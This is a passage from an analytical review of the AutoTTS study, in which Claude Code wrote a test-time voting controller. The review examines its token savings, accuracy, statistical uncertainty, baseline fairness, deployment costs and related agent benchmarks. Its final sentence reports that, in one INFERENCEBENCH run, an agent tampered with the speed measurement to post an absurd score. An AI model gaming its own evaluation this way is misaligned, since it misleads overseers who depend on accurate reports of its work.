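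SC@64 is the easiest of the four rules to beat on tokens. CMC used 64% fewer tokens than ESC, 59% fewer than Parallel-Probe and about 35% fewer than ASC. Switching from SC@64 to ASC could achieve about three-quarters of CMC's token saving, with the same average accuracy.

Even the 35% depends on how the averages are taken. It compares the average token totals of CMC and ASC. Averaging the four models' percentage savings instead gives 30%, because CMC used 5% more tokens than ASC with Qwen3-4B. The published 69.5% seems to be an average of percentages, since the totals give 69.4%. The AutoTTS and Parallel-Probe papers also disagree about ASC's token use with Qwen3-4B. With the Parallel-Probe paper's higher counts, the saving in average totals would be 37%.

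At β = 1, CMC was 1.9 points more accurate than SC@64 and used 43% fewer tokens. It was also 1.9 points more accurate than ASC, but used 22.5% more tokens.

A user can mix the two settings to compare them with ASC at equal token use. Running β = 1 on a random 61% of questions and β = 0.5 on the rest would average 507,000 tokens, the same as ASC. The expected accuracy would be 46.4%, 1.2 points above ASC.

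The saving and the gain in accuracy come from different settings of β, so they can't be claimed together. The researchers based their final choice on AIME24 accuracy, which is higher at β = 1 (65.2%) than at β = 0.5 (63.5%), but the headline saving comes from β = 0.5. The researchers probably didn't pick 0.5 to suit the held-out results, since it is the default in the program that Claude Code wrote.

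### Most of the gain comes from one model

With Qwen3-1.7B, CMC raised accuracy from 34.3% under a full vote to 38.6% at β = 0.5 and 40.6% at β = 1. No other model gained much. Across the other models, SC@64 and ASC both average 48.8%, while CMC averages 47.5% at β = 0.5 and 49.2% at β = 1, where it uses 28% more tokens than ASC.

CMC at β = 0.5 matches the full vote on average only because a gain of 4.3 points with one model offsets losses with the other three. Accuracy falls by about 1.7 points with both the smallest model and the largest, Qwen3-8B, and by 0.4 with Qwen3-4B. Based on these results, someone who runs Qwen3-8B can expect to lose some accuracy in exchange for the saving.

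The next table compares CMC with ASC in each pairing of a model and a contest.

| Model and contest | ASC | CMC, β = 0.5 | CMC, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, AIME25 | 28.9%, 654,000 tokens | 28.6%, 250,000 | 31.1%, 475,000 |
| 0.6B, HMMT25 | 18.1%, 581,000 | 14.9%, 258,000 | 18.0%, 487,000 |
| 1.7B, AIME25 | 44.4%, 601,000 | 46.7%, 328,000 | 49.0%, 613,000 |
| 1.7B, HMMT25 | 24.2%, 586,000 | 30.5%, 359,000 | 32.1%, 680,000 |
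| 4B, AIME25 | 76.4%, 277,000 | 73.8%, 332,000 | 74.4%, 610,000 |
| 4B, HMMT25 | 44.0%, 389,000 | 45.7%, 365,000 | 46.5%, 687,000 |
| 8B, AIME25 | 76.7%, 406,000 | 74.1%, 361,000 | 75.8%, 672,000 |
| 8B, HMMT25 | 48.8%, 565,000 | 48.1%, 397,000 | 49.5%, 749,000 |

CMC's best result was with Qwen3-1.7B on HMMT25, where at β = 0.5 it scored 6.3 points higher than ASC with 39% fewer tokens. At that setting, it also beat ASC on both measures with Qwen3-1.7B on AIME25 and with Qwen3-4B on HMMT25. At β = 1, it did so only with Qwen3-0.6B on AIME25.

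With Qwen3-4B on AIME25, ASC was more accurate than CMC and used fewer tokens. It scored 76.4% with 277,000 tokens, while CMC scored 73.8% with 332,000. With β raised to 1, CMC used more than twice as many tokens as ASC and still scored two points lower. The Parallel-Probe paper reports 76.6% with 325,000 tokens for ASC on the same model and benchmark, which makes the token gap smaller but still leaves ASC ahead on both measures. ASC also beat CMC at β = 1 on both measures with Qwen3-8B on AIME25.

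The other nine of the sixteen comparisons are trade-offs, in which the more accurate rule used more tokens. To help judge these, we can mix CMC's two settings of β to match ASC's token use. The mixture is about 5.9 points more accurate than ASC with Qwen3-1.7B and about 1.2 points less accurate with Qwen3-8B. No mixture is needed with Qwen3-0.6B, because β = 1 is a point more accurate than ASC and uses 22% fewer tokens. With Qwen3-4B, β = 0.5 uses slightly more tokens than ASC and scores about half a point less. At equal token use, CMC therefore beats ASC with the two smaller models and loses to it with the two larger ones. CMC gives priority to branches that finish early, which may explain its advantage with the smaller models.

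The large gain with Qwen3-1.7B is plausible. *Compare to Correct* (2026) tested methods that choose among answers using the model's own token probabilities. These scored 29% to 31% with this model on HMMT25, close to CMC's 30.5% and 32.1% and well above the plain vote's 24.2%. The two studies generated their answers separately, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a plain vote misses correct answers that this model produces.

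### Five of eight pairings and three of four models

Zheng and colleagues write that CMC at β = 1 scores higher than every human-designed rule in five of the eight pairings in the table above.

| Model | AIME25 | HMMT25 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +1.4 points | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +4.3 | +7.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.2 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.1 | +0.6 |

The count is based only on accuracy. In four of the five wins, CMC used more tokens than ASC, though always fewer than SC@64. At β = 0.5, the setting that produced the headline saving, CMC scored highest in three of the eight pairings.

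CMC had four rivals, but three of them, SC@64, ASC and ESC, end with almost the same answers. In practice it had two competitors, the plain vote and Parallel-Probe, so coming first was easier than it sounds. If CMC and these two were equally good and the eight pairings were independent, CMC would come first in at least five of them about 9% of the time, so the result is mild evidence in its favour.

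The paper also reports that CMC outperforms every human-designed rule on average with three of the four models. The margins are 0.5 points with Qwen3-0.6B, 6.3 with Qwen3-1.7B and 0.1 with Qwen3-4B. The 0.1-point margin is too small to count as a win. Before rounding, the averages are 60.45% for CMC and 60.40% for Parallel-Probe, a difference of about two correct runs out of 3,840. The paper rounds each contest score to a tenth of a point, so the exact scores could show a tie or a small loss. CMC's shortfall of about 0.1 points with Qwen3-8B is also too small to be meaningful.

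Zheng and colleagues also plot accuracy against tokens over a range of budgets, and write that CMC's curve lies above the others in all four settings shown. These are Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on AIME25, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on HMMT25. At β = 1, CMC won all four of these pairings, and the three it lost are among the four not plotted. The plotted pairings may have been chosen to show each model once, but they still make CMC look better than all eight would.

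The advantage isn't always clear, even among the plotted pairings. With Qwen3-8B on HMMT25, mixing the two published settings of β to match ASC's 565,000 tokens gives 48.8%, the same score as ASC.

### How much could be luck

Each contest has only 30 problems, so CMC's 1.9-point lead over ASC at β = 1, averaged over the four models, amounts to about one extra problem out of 60.

The researchers ran each rule 64 times per problem, which reduces the effect of drawing recorded branches at random. If the runs were independent, the remaining standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) would be at most 1.1 points for a score on one contest. It is probably smaller, because on most problems a vote over many branches gives the same answer almost every time. More runs can't reduce the effect of which problems the contest organisers happened to set. If AIME25 happened to include two problems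 that suit CMC unusually well, CMC would benefit in all 64 runs.

The gains vary a lot between contests. Compared with SC@64, CMC at β = 1 scored 5.4 points higher with Qwen3-8B on AIME24, 0.9 lower on AIME25 and 0.6 higher on HMMT25. With Qwen3-1.7B, it scored 2.1 points lower on AIME24, then 4.6 and 7.9 higher on the other two. Averaged over the models, the gain was 1.6 points on AIME24 and 1.9 on the held-out contests. These averages show no sign that the controller is overfitted to AIME24, but one model's gain on one contest is a poor guide to its gain on another.

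In the published scores for the eight held-out pairings, the difference between CMC at β = 1 and ASC ranges from −2.0 to +7.9 points. Treating these differences as independent gives a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.8 to +4.5 points for the average gain. For β = 0.5, the interval is about −2.6 to +2.8, so the claim that it keeps the same accuracy as ASC holds only to within two or three points. The true intervals may be wider, because all four models face the same problems and a problem that suits CMC with one model may suit it with others.

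A better estimate would compare the rules problem by problem. This is called a paired test, and it removes the large differences in difficulty between problems. For Qwen3-1.7B on HMMT25, it would work as follows:

1. For each of the 30 problems, calculate the share of the 64 runs in which CMC was right and subtract the same share for ASC.
2. Average the 30 differences. The published scores show that the result would be 7.9 points.
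3. Flip the sign of each difference at random and average them again. If the rules were equally good, each difference could just as easily have gone the other way.
4. Repeat the third step thousands of times and count how often the average is at least 7.9 points in either direction. If this is rare, luck is an unlikely explanation for the gain.

The result depends on how the gain is spread over the problems. If CMC scored 79 points higher than ASC on three problems and the same on the other 27, the average gain would be 7.9 points. Three differences have eight possible combinations of signs, and two of these give an average of at least 7.9 points in either direction, so luck would produce such a result 25% of the time. If CMC instead scored 19.75 points higher on twelve problems and tied on the rest, the average would again be 7.9, but only two of 4,096 combinations would match it, or 0.05%.

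The published results contain only averages, so these invented cases would look identical in them. The researchers can use their saved runs to tell the cases apart, without generating new model output.

To test the overall claim, they would average each problem's difference over the four models, then apply the same steps to the 60 resulting differences. Treating all 240 problem-model pairs as independent would exaggerate the evidence. With 60 problems, a gain of 1.9 points is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the standard deviation of the differences is below about 7 points. That is hard to meet when a rule can gain or lose tens of points on a single problem.

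The AutoTTS paper gives no margins of error for its scores, although other studies in this field do. *Compare to Correct* reports margins between 1.3 and 4.4 points for various methods with Qwen3 models on these two contests. The widest, ±4.42, is for Qwen3-1.7B on HMMT25. That same model and contest account for about half of CMC's total gain over ASC at β = 1.

Published error margins can also be misleadingly small. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) reports voting accuracies with margins of 0.4 points or less. For instance, the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 90.3% ± 0.1 on AIME 2025 with a budget of a million tokens per problem. These margins account for chance in which samples a method draws, but not in which problems are on the test. With 30 problems and a score near 90%, the choice of problems has a standard error of about five points.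 Iwase and colleagues do account for this when they study how their method depends on difficulty, because there they resample the problems.

### Whether the rivals had a fair chance

All the rules ran on the same recordings and could use up to 64 branches, so the comparison is fair in those two respects. It is less fair in its settings, because Claude Code chose CMC's constants while it had the AIME24 results, whereas ASC and ESC used the settings from their original papers. Nobody tuned those settings for these models or this kind of contest.

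To plot accuracy against tokens, Zheng and colleagues varied only the maximum number of branches for the human-designed rules, but for CMC they varied β, which also changes the confidence required to stop.

Keeping the threshold fixed matters most for ASC. Lowering ASC's maximum saves tokens only on questions where the answers stay divided. When all the branches agree, ASC stops after four of them whether the maximum is 16 or 64. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.91, the value CMC uses at β = 0.5, would let ASC stop after three, saving a quarter of the tokens on those questions. The plots therefore omit settings that might have brought ASC's curve closer to CMC's.

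The headline comparison is also between CMC at β = 0.5, which can open at most 34 branches, and a version of ASC that can open 64. ASC's token use corresponds to about 43, 35, 19 and 26 finished branches per problem for the four models, from smallest to largest. If every ASC run either stopped after about five branches or continued to the maximum, lowering the maximum to 34 would reduce its average from 507,000 tokens to about 290,000, less than CMC's 331,000. If ASC used the same number of branches on every problem, its average would fall only to about 470,000. The true figure is between these two estimates, probably nearer 290,000, because most questions produce either early agreement or a long disagreement.

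ASC would lose some accuracy with the lower maximum, because it would settle close votes with fewer branches. The loss might be small, but only a replay could measure it. Much of the 35% saving may therefore come from the lower maximum rather than from CMC's more complex rules.

Tuning ASC is unlikely to close the gap with Qwen3-1.7B, where CMC beats even the full vote that ASC tries to predict.

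A fairer comparison would run ASC on AIME24 with a grid of thresholds and maximums, choose the most accurate setting at each level of token use, and then run those settings unchanged on the held-out contests. This would give ASC the same chance to adapt to AIME24 that CMC had, and it would require no new recordings.

Parallel-Probe probably has less to gain from tuning. In the paper that introduced it, Zheng and colleagues varied the length of its warm-up and how long it keeps branches that disagree, and found that this mainly moved it along the same curve of accuracy against tokens. They tested this only with the two smallest models and over a narrow range of settings.

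Iwase and colleagues instead run ASC and ESC at a range of settings and find how many tokens each method needs to reach a target accuracy. They define the target as a share of the improvement that a full vote makes over a single attempt. To get 99% of that improvement on AIME 2025 with Nemotron3-30B, an open model from Nvidia, ASC needed 21% as many tokens as the plain vote. In two of the twelve pairings in their main comparison, ASC never reached the 99% target. Applying this method to AutoTTS would mean comparing how many tokens CMC and ASC each need for the same accuracy, instead of choosing between β = 0.5 and β = 1.

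The comparison also includes few rival rules. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes several other adaptive voting rules. ReASC uses the model's token probabilities, and RASC uses a trained network to judge the reasoning in each branch. Neither could run through CMC's interface, which doesn't provide this information. BlendASC shares one budget among many questions and gives more samples to those with less certain answers. DSC, which the AutoTTS paper mentions but doesn't test, also divides samples among questions according to their estimated difficulty. A rule of this kind could save tokens that both ASC and CMC spend on questions the model is unlikely to solve. The short-m@k rule is a more direct rival than any of these.

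### A later test with different scoring

*From Pareto to Preference* uses CMC as a comparison method and ranks it very differently on two contests. AutoTTS's lead author is also one of this paper's three joint first authors, so the check isn't fully independent. The paper uses its own recordings and counts a replay of the whole contest as a success only if it meets all three of a simulated user's limits, on accuracy, waiting time and average cost. The table shows the success rates for 100 simulated users, with 1,000 replays for each. AIME26 is the 2026 contest, which the AutoTTS study didn't use.

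| Rule | AIME26 | HMMT25 |
|---|---|---|
| ASC | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| ESC | 6.2% | 11.8% |
| Parallel-Probe with self-revision | 23.9% | 18.1% |
| AutoTTS, β = 0.5 | 10.5% | 7.3% |
| AutoTTS, β = 1 | 30.1% | 0.0% |

At β = 1, the AutoTTS controller (CMC) came first of these five on AIME26 and last on HMMT25, where it scored zero. The zero doesn't mean that it solved no problems. In the AutoTTS study, CMC at β = 1 averaged 36.5% on HMMT25, compared with 33.8% for ASC. The combined score treats a rule that is accurate and cheap but slightly too slow for a user the same as one that gets every answer wrong, and it doesn't show which requirement the rule missed.

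## Using the algorithm on other models and in live systems

Zheng and colleagues also ran CMC in two settings less similar to the one where Claude Code developed it. In the first, they kept the HMMT25 contest but switched to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Meta Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1 model. In the second, they kept Qwen3-1.7B but switched from mathematics to the science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

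| Rule | Llama-based model, HMMT25 | Qwen3-1.7B, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| SC@64 | 26.7%, 986,000 tokens | 41.3%, 510,000 tokens |
| ASC | 26.5%, 583,000 | 41.0%, 186,000 |
| ESC | 26.7%, 952,000 | 41.3%, 392,000 |
| CMC, β = 0.5 | 26.3%, 279,000 | 41.6%, 151,000 |
| CMC, β = 1 | 27.2%, 534,000 | 41.6%, 270,000 |

With the Llama-based model, CMC at β = 1 scored 0.7 points higher than ASC and used 8% fewer tokens. At β = 0.5, it used 52% fewer tokens than ASC and scored 0.2 points lower. This fits the main comparison, where CMC did best against ASC with models whose branches often disagree. ASC needed the equivalent of about 38 finished branches per problem with the Llama-based model.

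On GPQA-Diamond, CMC at β = 0.5 scored 0.6 points higher than ASC and used 19% fewer tokens. Raising β to 1 increased token use by 79% without improving accuracy, and CMC then used 45% more tokens than ASC.

The token savings are more reliable than the accuracy differences. A lead of 0.7 points on 30 problems is about a fifth of a problem, and a lead of 0.6 points on 198 questions is about one question.

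With Qwen3-1.7B at β = 0.5, CMC beat the full vote by 4.3 points in mathematics but by only 0.3 on the science questions. CMC's preference for short branches could explain the difference if correct answers to the science questions are no shorter than wrong ones. Hassid and colleagues found this pattern for larger models on the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond.

Neither test includes Parallel-Probe, and neither changes both the model and the subject. The Llama-based model is also more like the Qwen3 models than its name suggests, because it too writes long chains of reasoning, which it learned from DeepSeek-R1. The results support Zheng and colleagues' limited conclusion that CMC is not tightly overfitted to Qwen models and mathematics.

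Every model in the study dates from 2025 and has at most 8 billion parameters, so we don't know how much CMC would help a current frontier model. It may help little, because a strong model often needs only one attempt, as in Yang and colleagues' test. CMC at β = 0.5 can't stop early until four branches have finished.

### What the token counts leave out

A rule that saves tokens in a study may not save a user money or time. In *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, Emadi (2026) suggests checking how a study counts success, what information the system had and which costs the comparison omits. AutoTTS does well on the first two, since it scores the single answer a controller returns and hides the correct answers from the controller, but it is weak on costs.

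The formula AutoTTS uses to count tokens can include those used by probes, but the reported totals appear to cover only the branches. *From Pareto to Preference* puts each probe at about 30 tokens. At that rate, probing every 500 tokens would raise CMC's average at β = 0.5 from 331,000 to about 351,000 tokens. CMC would then use 31% fewer tokens than ASC, which needs no probes, rather than 35% fewer.

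A live version could skip many of the probes. CMC doesn't use the answers of unfinished branches until at least one branch has finished, so probes before then don't affect its decisions. When it extends an agreeing branch by two or three intervals at once, it uses only the last answer.

The amount of computation probing takes also depends on the server. If the server keeps a branch's intermediate results in memory, the model can answer the probe and then resume. Otherwise, it has to reread the branch at each probe, which adds up to about 250,000 reread tokens for a 16,000-token branch. CMC can't run on a hosted service that hides the reasoning or won't continue a partial response. An operator could measure the added computation by logging the tokens written and reread for each probe, then comparing the total processing time with probes on and off.

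The AutoTTS paper reports only total tokens, although the software that Claude Code used also returns sequential tokens, which indicate the waiting time. The published controller extends its branches one after another in a loop. This is harmless in replay, but a live system that ran the loop as written would generate all 331,000 tokens in sequence, which would take 55 minutes at 100 tokens a second.

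An engineer could instead send all of a round's extensions to the model at once. CMC chooses the leader before a round begins, so this wouldn't change which branches it extends. Suppose that at β = 0.5 four branches with matching answers finish after 12,000 tokens and CMC stops two rounds later. The run would then take about 14,000 sequential tokens, or a little over two minutes, compared with about five minutes for a full vote. But if the answers stay divided, CMC may take longer than the full vote, because it opens its last branches about 9,000 tokens after the first.

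The right measurement is the time from question to answer on named hardware, both on average and for the slowest 5% of questions, and it should cover busy periods. *ATEST* (2026) reports that the same four-sample query used up to 4.1 times more energy when other jobs heavily loaded the GPU. One mode of its method estimates how much energy sampling uses as it runs, while another sets the budget from earlier measurements and the GPU's state at the start. Under changing load, the first mode answered every query within the energy budget. The second postponed up to 42.4% of queries, though it remained a strong choice under stable load. CMC receives no information about load, so an operator would have to adjust β.

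**Memory.** While a branch is open, the server stores intermediate results for each of its tokens. For Qwen3-8B at standard 16-bit precision, this takes about 147 kilobytes per token. If no branch has finished by the time CMC at β = 1 opens its 64th, it has written 290,000 tokens. Their intermediate results would take up about 43 gigabytes, on top of the 16 gigabytes for the model. Sixty-four open branches of 10,000 tokens each would need 94 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte GPU holds. ASC keeps only one branch open, so it needs less than 5 gigabytes even for a branch of 32,000 tokens.

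Memory limits how many users a server can handle at once, so an operator would measure peak memory per question and the number of questions answered per hour at a fixed waiting time.

CMC counts a branch as agreeing with the leader only if their answers are identical. This works for whole numbers and multiple-choice letters, but it treats ½ and 0.5 as different answers unless other software first converts them to the same form. It doesn't work for programs or essays, because two good answers almost never match word for word.

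On such a task, the first branch to finish would become the leader and every other branch would appear to disagree. CMC would keep opening branches up to its cap, drop most of them after 8 or 12 rounds of disagreement, and return an answer with one vote. It would need a separate test of equivalence, such as algebra software for formulas or a shared set of test inputs for programs. People could label a sample of answer pairs to find out how often that test wrongly treats answers as the same or different. The operator would then rerun CMC with the test in place and include the test's compute in the total.

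Emadi also counts the cost of building a system, which AutoTTS users can avoid by reusing CMC unchanged. A new search for Qwen3-8B would need about 55 million recorded tokens for 30 problems. The recordings would cost about $22 at the earlier price of 40 cents per million tokens, and the search itself about $40. If the new controller saved as many tokens as CMC does at β = 0.5, the search would pay for itself after about 190 questions compared with a full vote, or 1,450 compared with ASC. These figures exclude engineers' time, which would probably cost more than either the recordings or the search.

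### Limits on accuracy, time and cost together

*From Pareto to Preference* includes waiting time and the cost of probes in its tests. Its method, PersonTTS, has an agent write a controller for one simulated user. The score is the success rate, the share of whole-contest replays that meet all three of the user's limits. Accuracy and cost are averaged over the questions, but waiting time is measured on the slowest question. The researchers calculate it from recorded timings, adding up steps that run in sequence and taking the slowest branch for steps that run in parallel. A token from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model adds four times as much to the cost as one from the 8-billion-parameter model.

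The researchers tested 1,260 fixed combinations of model, number of branches, length and rounds of self-revision, then drew users' limits from the range of results so that the limits would be realistic. The success rates reported earlier came from 100 such users. The table below shows results for a second group of 20 users, on contests that the agent didn't use in its search.

| Method | AIME26 | HMMT25 |
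|---|---|---|
| ASC | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| ESC | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Parallel-Probe with self-revision | 9.4% | 11.5% |
| AutoTTS, β = 0.5 | 16.0% | 3.2% |
| AutoTTS, β = 1 | 35.5% | 0.2% |
| PersonTTS, new search for each user | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| PersonTTS, reusing earlier searches | 83.9% | 77.3% |

At β = 1, AutoTTS again does well on AIME26 but almost never succeeds on HMMT25. Lowering β usually reduces accuracy, time and cost together. On HMMT25, lowering β raised the success rate slightly, so time or cost was probably the obstacle at β = 1. On AIME26, it reduced the success rate, so accuracy was probably the obstacle at β = 0.5.

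Unlike accuracy per token, this measure doesn't reward a controller for doing better than a limit requires. The rule about the slowest question is especially hard to meet. If each of 30 questions independently has a 98% chance of finishing in time, the contest meets the limit only 55% of the time.

How often a program succeeds also depends on whether its failures occur in the same replay. The paper gives an invented example of two programs with the same sets of accuracies, waiting times and costs over three replays. For one user, the first program succeeds in two replays because its low accuracy and high cost occur in the same replay. The second program succeeds in only one because they occur in different replays.

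PersonTTS has large advantages over CMC in this test. Its agent is given the user's limits, and its controllers can choose among six models and have a branch revise its work, while CMC has only β. The gap therefore shows the value of designing for the user's requirements, but it is weak evidence of how good CMC's rules are for a single model.

The searches were also cheap. Five rounds with Claude Opus 4.6 cost an average of $10.30 per user on AIME and $12.34 on HMMT, or $7.40 and $8.84 when the agent could reuse earlier work. But controllers transferred poorly between contests. Unchanged controllers written for AIME users with similar limits succeeded in 25.1% of replays on HMMT25, and those written for HMMT users succeeded in 43.0% on AIME26. Someone with a new kind of task would do better to run a new search than to use an existing controller.

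### Many questions with one budget

CMC handles one question at a time, but someone running a benchmark or a large batch of questions has a total budget to divide among them. CMC divides it indirectly by opening more branches when confidence stays low, so the questions with the lowest confidence tend to get the most tokens.

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, examines when giving harder questions more attempts is a good policy. If a model solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt, one more attempt after k earlier ones raises the chance of at least one success by

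p · (1 − p)^k.

This is largest when p = 1/(k + 1). After three attempts, a fourth adds 10.5 percentage points if p is 25%, but only 1.9 points if p is 2% and 0.1 points if p is 90%. The best division of a fixed budget therefore favours questions of middling difficulty and may give nothing to the hardest. With r = −ln(1 − p), the ideal number of attempts is

k* = ln(r/λ) ÷ r, or zero if r is below λ,

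where the size of the budget determines λ. With λ at 0.1, a question that the model solves 2% of the time gets no attempts, one at 20% gets about 3.6, one at 50% about 2.8 and one at 90% about 1.4. A larger budget lowers λ and moves the peak towards harder questions.

Bae tested this on stored answers to mathematics and programming problems, with an average of 16 attempts per problem. For models that already solved most of the problems, the best published rule that favours hard questions achieved at least half of the possible improvement over dividing the attempts equally. On the hardest sets it achieved at most 13%, even though Bae gave it the true success rates.

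Information about individual problems mattered more than the choice of policy. Bae also studied the case where a checker confirms each correct answer, so solved problems get no further attempts. Without information about individual problems, no policy beat the simplest one, cycling through the unsolved problems, by more than 0.3 points. Thompson sampling, a standard method, draws a plausible success rate for each problem from the available evidence and attempts the problem with the highest draw. Given a related model's past results on the same problems, it raised the share solved by Pythia-1.4B, a small and weak model, from 14% to 27%.

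The advantage depends on accurate information about the problems and a reliable checker. It disappeared when the correlation between the past results and the true success rates fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. Difficulty ratings that Gemini and Claude gave from the text of the problems alone had correlations of 0.36 to 0.40 for the Pythia models and added at most 1.7 points. A 5% chance of the checker accepting a wrong answer removed almost all of the gain.

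On a batch of questions, CMC may waste tokens on problems the model can't solve. Low confidence can mean that the correct answer is narrowly ahead or that all the branches' answers are guesses, and CMC opens more branches in both cases. It has no rule for stopping when many branches have finished without any sign of agreement.

The analogy has limits. Bae's model divides whole attempts among questions and explicitly doesn't cover how to spend computation within one. CMC can't move tokens to another question, and a user who asks only one question may want every reasonable effort spent on it. Bae also counts a question as solved if any attempt succeeds, but CMC has to pick an answer by voting. Extra votes help most when the correct answer has a narrow lead, and they reduce accuracy when a wrong answer is more common. With voting, it may still be best to spend the most computation on questions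 of medium difficulty, but Bae's formula doesn't give the right amounts.

The AutoTTS recordings could be used to test a combination of the two ideas. Qwen3-4B's success rate on each AIME25 problem could serve as the past results for Qwen3-8B. CMC would run at a low β on problems that the smaller model always or never solves and at a high β on the rest, using the same total tokens as a run at one fixed β. This would show whether past results help on a repeated benchmark, but a user with a new question wouldn't have any.

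### Replications and deployments

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the AutoTTS search or CMC's results, and there appear to be no public reports of anyone using CMC in a product. VentureBeat calls CMC a "drop-in replacement" for other controllers and expects savings in production, but names no company that has tried it.

*From Pareto to Preference* comes closest to a replication. It confirms that an agent can write useful controllers from recordings in five rounds, with new recordings and a different goal. But it has the same lead author as AutoTTS and doesn't repeat the original search or comparison of accuracy and tokens. Like AutoTTS, it relies entirely on replay, and according to the paper, deployment would require testing on the intended workload.

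A first live run of CMC at β = 0.5 on all 60 held-out problems with Qwen3-8B would take about 23 million tokens, or roughly $9 at 40 cents per million. Several such runs would show whether CMC's accuracy and token use match the replay results, and would provide the first measurements of its waiting time and memory use.

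## How much of the research the agent did

Claude Code wrote the controllers and chose their constants. People did nearly everything before and after that, from choosing the question to writing the paper.

| Step | People | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Chose to look for better ways of dividing tokens among attempts | |
| Actions and measure | Defined what a controller can do, and scored it on accuracy and total tokens | |
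| Data | Chose the models and contests, and recorded the branches | |
| Constraints | Required a single setting, β, and a new mechanism | |
| Starting code | Supplied three rival rules, their logs, and functions for counting votes and calculating confidence | Read and reused it |
| Diagnosis | Found faults in trial searches | Found faults in earlier controllers |
| Programs | | Wrote the controllers and the formulas for their thresholds |
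| Final tests and paper | Chose the final controller, ran the comparisons and wrote the paper | Wrote comments explaining its programs |

The instructions already sketch parts of a controller. Their examples of thresholds that should depend on β include a warm-up, a patience limit for pruning, a stability window, a confidence threshold and a "per-step probe burst", and CMC has a counterpart to each of these five. The instructions also include a warning that early answers are often wrong and a request to reuse the supplied functions, which CMC does to find its leading answer and calculate the confidence. Claude Code's clearest contributions are the running average of confidence and the opening of branches when that average stops rising, since neither appears in the instructions or the rival rules.

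Zheng and colleagues also corrected the search itself by introducing β after they saw trial searches go wrong. They don't report how many trial searches this took, and the $39.9 covers a single five-round search.

The agent had some influence on the paper's explanation of CMC, which closely follows the comments in the code, even on the stopping condition that almost never matters. The comments also wrongly describe a fixed budget of intervals for each round, a mistake the paper doesn't repeat. The program actually extends every active branch, so a round uses more tokens as the number of branches grows.

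### Designing environments or strategies

Zheng and colleagues argue that people should focus on designing environments and leave the strategies to agents. An environment can be reused for many searches, including later ones with better agents, while writing a stopping rule by hand produces only that rule. They therefore expect human insight to "compound over time".

OpenRSI, an open research community, is building environments of this kind on a much larger scale. It turns model-development projects into tasks where agents try to improve on a human recipe and a fixed program scores the result. One run of its sample task on pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model, takes 18,432 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s.

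One could argue instead that people had already narrowed the problem so much that Claude Code was only tuning a controller they had outlined. *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), a test of how well agents can speed up language models, raises a general version of this objection. If only a few well-known configurations matter in practice, a random search may do the same job as an agent while using fewer resources.

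The code is evidence against the strongest form of this objection, because Claude Code changed the program itself rather than tuning the numbers in a fixed one. CMC and the three predecessors named in its comments follow different rules for opening, extending and pausing branches. The one search without logs produced a worse controller, which suggests that the agent also learned from its earlier attempts.

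The objection is stronger for CMC's results, because Zheng and colleagues report no ordinary parameter search for comparison. Such a search could tune ASC and Parallel-Probe on the AIME24 recordings, or vary the constants in CMC. The agent's new code would have added little if the tuned older rules matched CMC on the held-out contests, and more if they fell well short.

A different weakness of the authors' view is that their environment came out of research on strategies. AutoTTS took its probes, intervals and recording method from Parallel-Probe, along with the knowledge that early majorities can mislead. A team that had never designed a controller by hand would have had trouble making these choices.

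Reusing an environment also takes work. *From Pareto to Preference* kept the general design but needed new recordings, and it added actions for choosing a model and revising an answer. People had to decide that these actions might be useful, which requires some idea of what a good strategy looks like. AutoTTS therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's: once people understand a problem well enough to specify the possible actions and the score, an agent can do much of the remaining design work cheaply.

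### Tasks with a score and cheap trials

Several features made this task suitable for a coding agent. Each controller gets a numerical score, so the agent doesn't have to judge whether an idea is interesting or important. Trials run on recordings, so testing a bad idea takes little compute. The program is short enough to rewrite in one round. Claude Code also started with three working rules and their results, which gave it a baseline to beat.

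An agent can do much better when it is told what score to aim for. In *Can Coding Agents Optimize Algorithms Autonomously?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code three optimisation problems from mathematics, each with a simple starting solution and a scoring program. One was to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The agent raised the score from 0.96 to 2.50 and was ready to stop. Liu and colleagues then told it that the record was 2.6359 and that they believed it could do better. It switched to different methods and set a new record.

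| Problem | Claude Code | Earlier record | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63598844 | 2.63598308 | 16.6 hours |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.38086945 | 0.38087532 | 30.8 hours |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5028628969 | 1.5028628983 | 40.4 hours |

All three improvements are smaller than 0.002%. They still count as improvements because anyone can check that a packing is valid and add up its radii. A controller has to work on new questions, so a lead that small on 30 contest problems would not be evidence that one controller is better than another.

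The agent didn't invent all of its methods. On the packing problem, it found a suggestion in an online discussion to optimise the circles' centres and radii together, which raised its score to 2.619. It also lost track of its own work during long sessions. On the autocorrelation problem, it tried the same method more than 15 times, even though it concluded each time that the method didn't help. The history folder in AutoTTS reduces this risk.

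*INFERENCEBENCH* is closer to AutoTTS in subject. Each agent had two hours and one H100 GPU to set up a server that runs a small language model, Mistral-7B, as fast as possible. The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and coding tool in 180 runs. They compared the agents' servers with standard server software and with two-hour automatic searches over that software's settings.

| Method | Speed relative to a basic server |
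|---|---|
| Automatic search (SMAC) | 11.53× |
| Random search | 10.20× |
| Best agent (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6) | 8.08× |
| vLLM, a standard server program, with default settings | 4.05× |

Nearly all the agents mentioned relevant techniques, but they tested few. In the median run, the agent tried only one set of non-default options for vLLM. Some agents found a good configuration and then failed to keep it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.89×, but would have scored 7.77× if it had submitted the best valid configuration it measured in each run. In one run, an agent interfered with the measurement, and its server reported a speed of 118 million tokens per second.

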